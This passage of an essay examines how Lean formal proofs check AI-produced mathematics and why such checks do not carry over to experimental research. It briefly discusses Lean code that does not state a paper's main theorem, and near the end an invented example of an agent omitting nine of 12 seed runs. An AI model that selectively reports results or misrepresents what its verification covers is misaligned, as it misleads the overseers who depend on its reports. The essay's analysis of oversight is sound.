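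A reader who wants to know why the hypothesis is true gains less. At 50 lines to a page, the compact edition would still be about 1,500 pages of code. The readable edition is about four times as long, so the shortest proof is evidently not the easiest to follow. Readers looking for the main ideas have far less to search in the shorter code, but someone still has to explain those ideas.

Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide, with help from AI, in the ordinary style of number theory. The November 22 version reduces the Riemann hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to 13 other hypotheses. The Lean code proves the result in full, but the guide does not yet prove any of the 13 outright. Two days after the release, mathematicians could be sure the theorem was true but did not yet have a complete explanation in familiar terms.

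### The October manuscripts

Only some of the work in OpenAI's October 6 release is in the strict format. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena, while Quanta Magazine puts the share of results with formal proofs at about a third. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an outside guide to the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

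A day later, the company withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena confirms that none of the three had Lean code. This is weak statistical evidence for the format, because there was only one underlying error and more than half of the manuscripts had no code. The better reason to credit Lean is that a wrong sign in a necessary step would normally make the proof fail.

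A paper can come with Lean code that does not check its main theorem. Xena looked at 290 theorems that came with code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper's main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more than it did, and it may have posted some formalizations before they were finished. Still, an overseer who only ticked a box for "Lean code provided" would have made the same mistake as a journal that never compares a completed checklist with the manuscript.

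### How the format leaves the search free

Lean does not prescribe how anyone finds a proof. A mathematician or an agent can guess, draw pictures, follow an analogy that later fails, or work backwards from the answer. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it would add formalizations as it obtained them, so for many results the Lean code came after the ordinary proof.

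This order resembles two-pass generation, but the second pass is safer in Lean. Converting an answer to JSON can change it without breaking the format, whereas Lean's kernel will reject a proof if the model garbles a step. The main danger is therefore that the model garbles the statement of the theorem.

Translation has also become much faster. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in September and could do it in 30 hours by November. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

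Formalization can also correct long-accepted work. While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. But a project can still fail in this format. In May, Meta released what it described as formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, which were full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine.

Nobody has compared similar agents with and without a requirement to finish in Lean, so this evidence doesn't measure the format's drawbacks. The October release suggests that the main drawback is delay. If OpenAI had held back every paper until its main theorem passed Lean's kernel, it would have avoided the withdrawals, but more than half of the papers would have had to wait.

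### Credit and understanding

A proof can be valid and still be unfair to other researchers. The Yang–Mills committee accepted OpenAI's proof but found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work behind its construction. A program can list every library theorem a proof uses. But if a model takes the central idea from a paper it saw in training, the code may contain no trace of that paper, and only someone who knows the field is likely to notice the missing credit.

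The committee had caused controversy by keeping the material private while it examined correctness and attribution. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful because it lets a proof appear with an account of what it establishes. But on November 25 they released everything they had, marked as unassessed, because they thought physicists should settle the policy through open discussion.

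Researchers may submit a correct proof that they don't understand. STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, has introduced a rule for 2027 that requires each submission to include a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the work. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone studies them. Authors who did this probably could not answer basic questions at the conference, which exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another.

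STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for the proof's main ideas, the difficulties and how the authors overcame them. Authors may use AI to prepare slides, but a person has to give the talk. The organizers will treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. This is in some tension with the policy document, which says the paper is still the main thing under review.

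The rule also makes bulk submission more work. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) supports the extra work but raises the concern that reviewers will judge non-native English speakers unfairly. Along with requiring the video, STOC limited each author to five papers and made submissions public under their authors' names. Even so, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

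The committee calls these policies experiments, and decisions on the papers are not due until February 2027, so nobody knows yet how well the videos work. A recording can show that an author can present an argument. It is a weaker test of whether the author can answer questions, one of the committee's main concerns, because an author can rehearse a talk and a reviewer can't interrupt it.

### Why experiments are different

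A Lean proof contains everything the checker needs to decide whether the theorem follows from the axioms. An experimental paper can't contain everything needed to check its claims, because they depend on events outside the text. Suppose an agent reports that a training method makes models more honest. Lean could confirm the arithmetic, and that a confidence interval is valid if the test questions are a random sample. It could not confirm that the sample was random, that the numbers came from the run the agent describes, or that the test measures honesty.

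The list of axioms for the Riemann hypothesis had three familiar entries. A similar list for the honesty claim would be long, and most disagreements about the claim would be about the entries. Programs can test some experimental claims against recorded results, as ARATest does, but they cannot check the results themselves or the choice of test.

The search also matters more in experiments than in mathematics. If an agent fails a thousand times before it finds a valid proof, leaving out the failures doesn't make the proof any less correct. But in the invented example with 12 random seeds, the nine runs that the agent left out changed what the result meant. A strict check on the finished paper can therefore ignore the search in mathematics, but not in experimental research.

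Researchers also rarely agree in advance on exactly what an experiment has to show. Mathematicians knew exactly what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had to show, and they had formalized the statement in Lean before Claude found a proof. An agent that runs an experiment often decides what to claim afterwards, and it can word the claim weakly enough for its evidence to support it.

Some computational research falls between the two. If an agent writes a new sorting program, Lean can prove that it sorts every possible list correctly, which no amount of testing could establish. But someone has to time the program to learn whether it is faster than existing ones on a particular computer.
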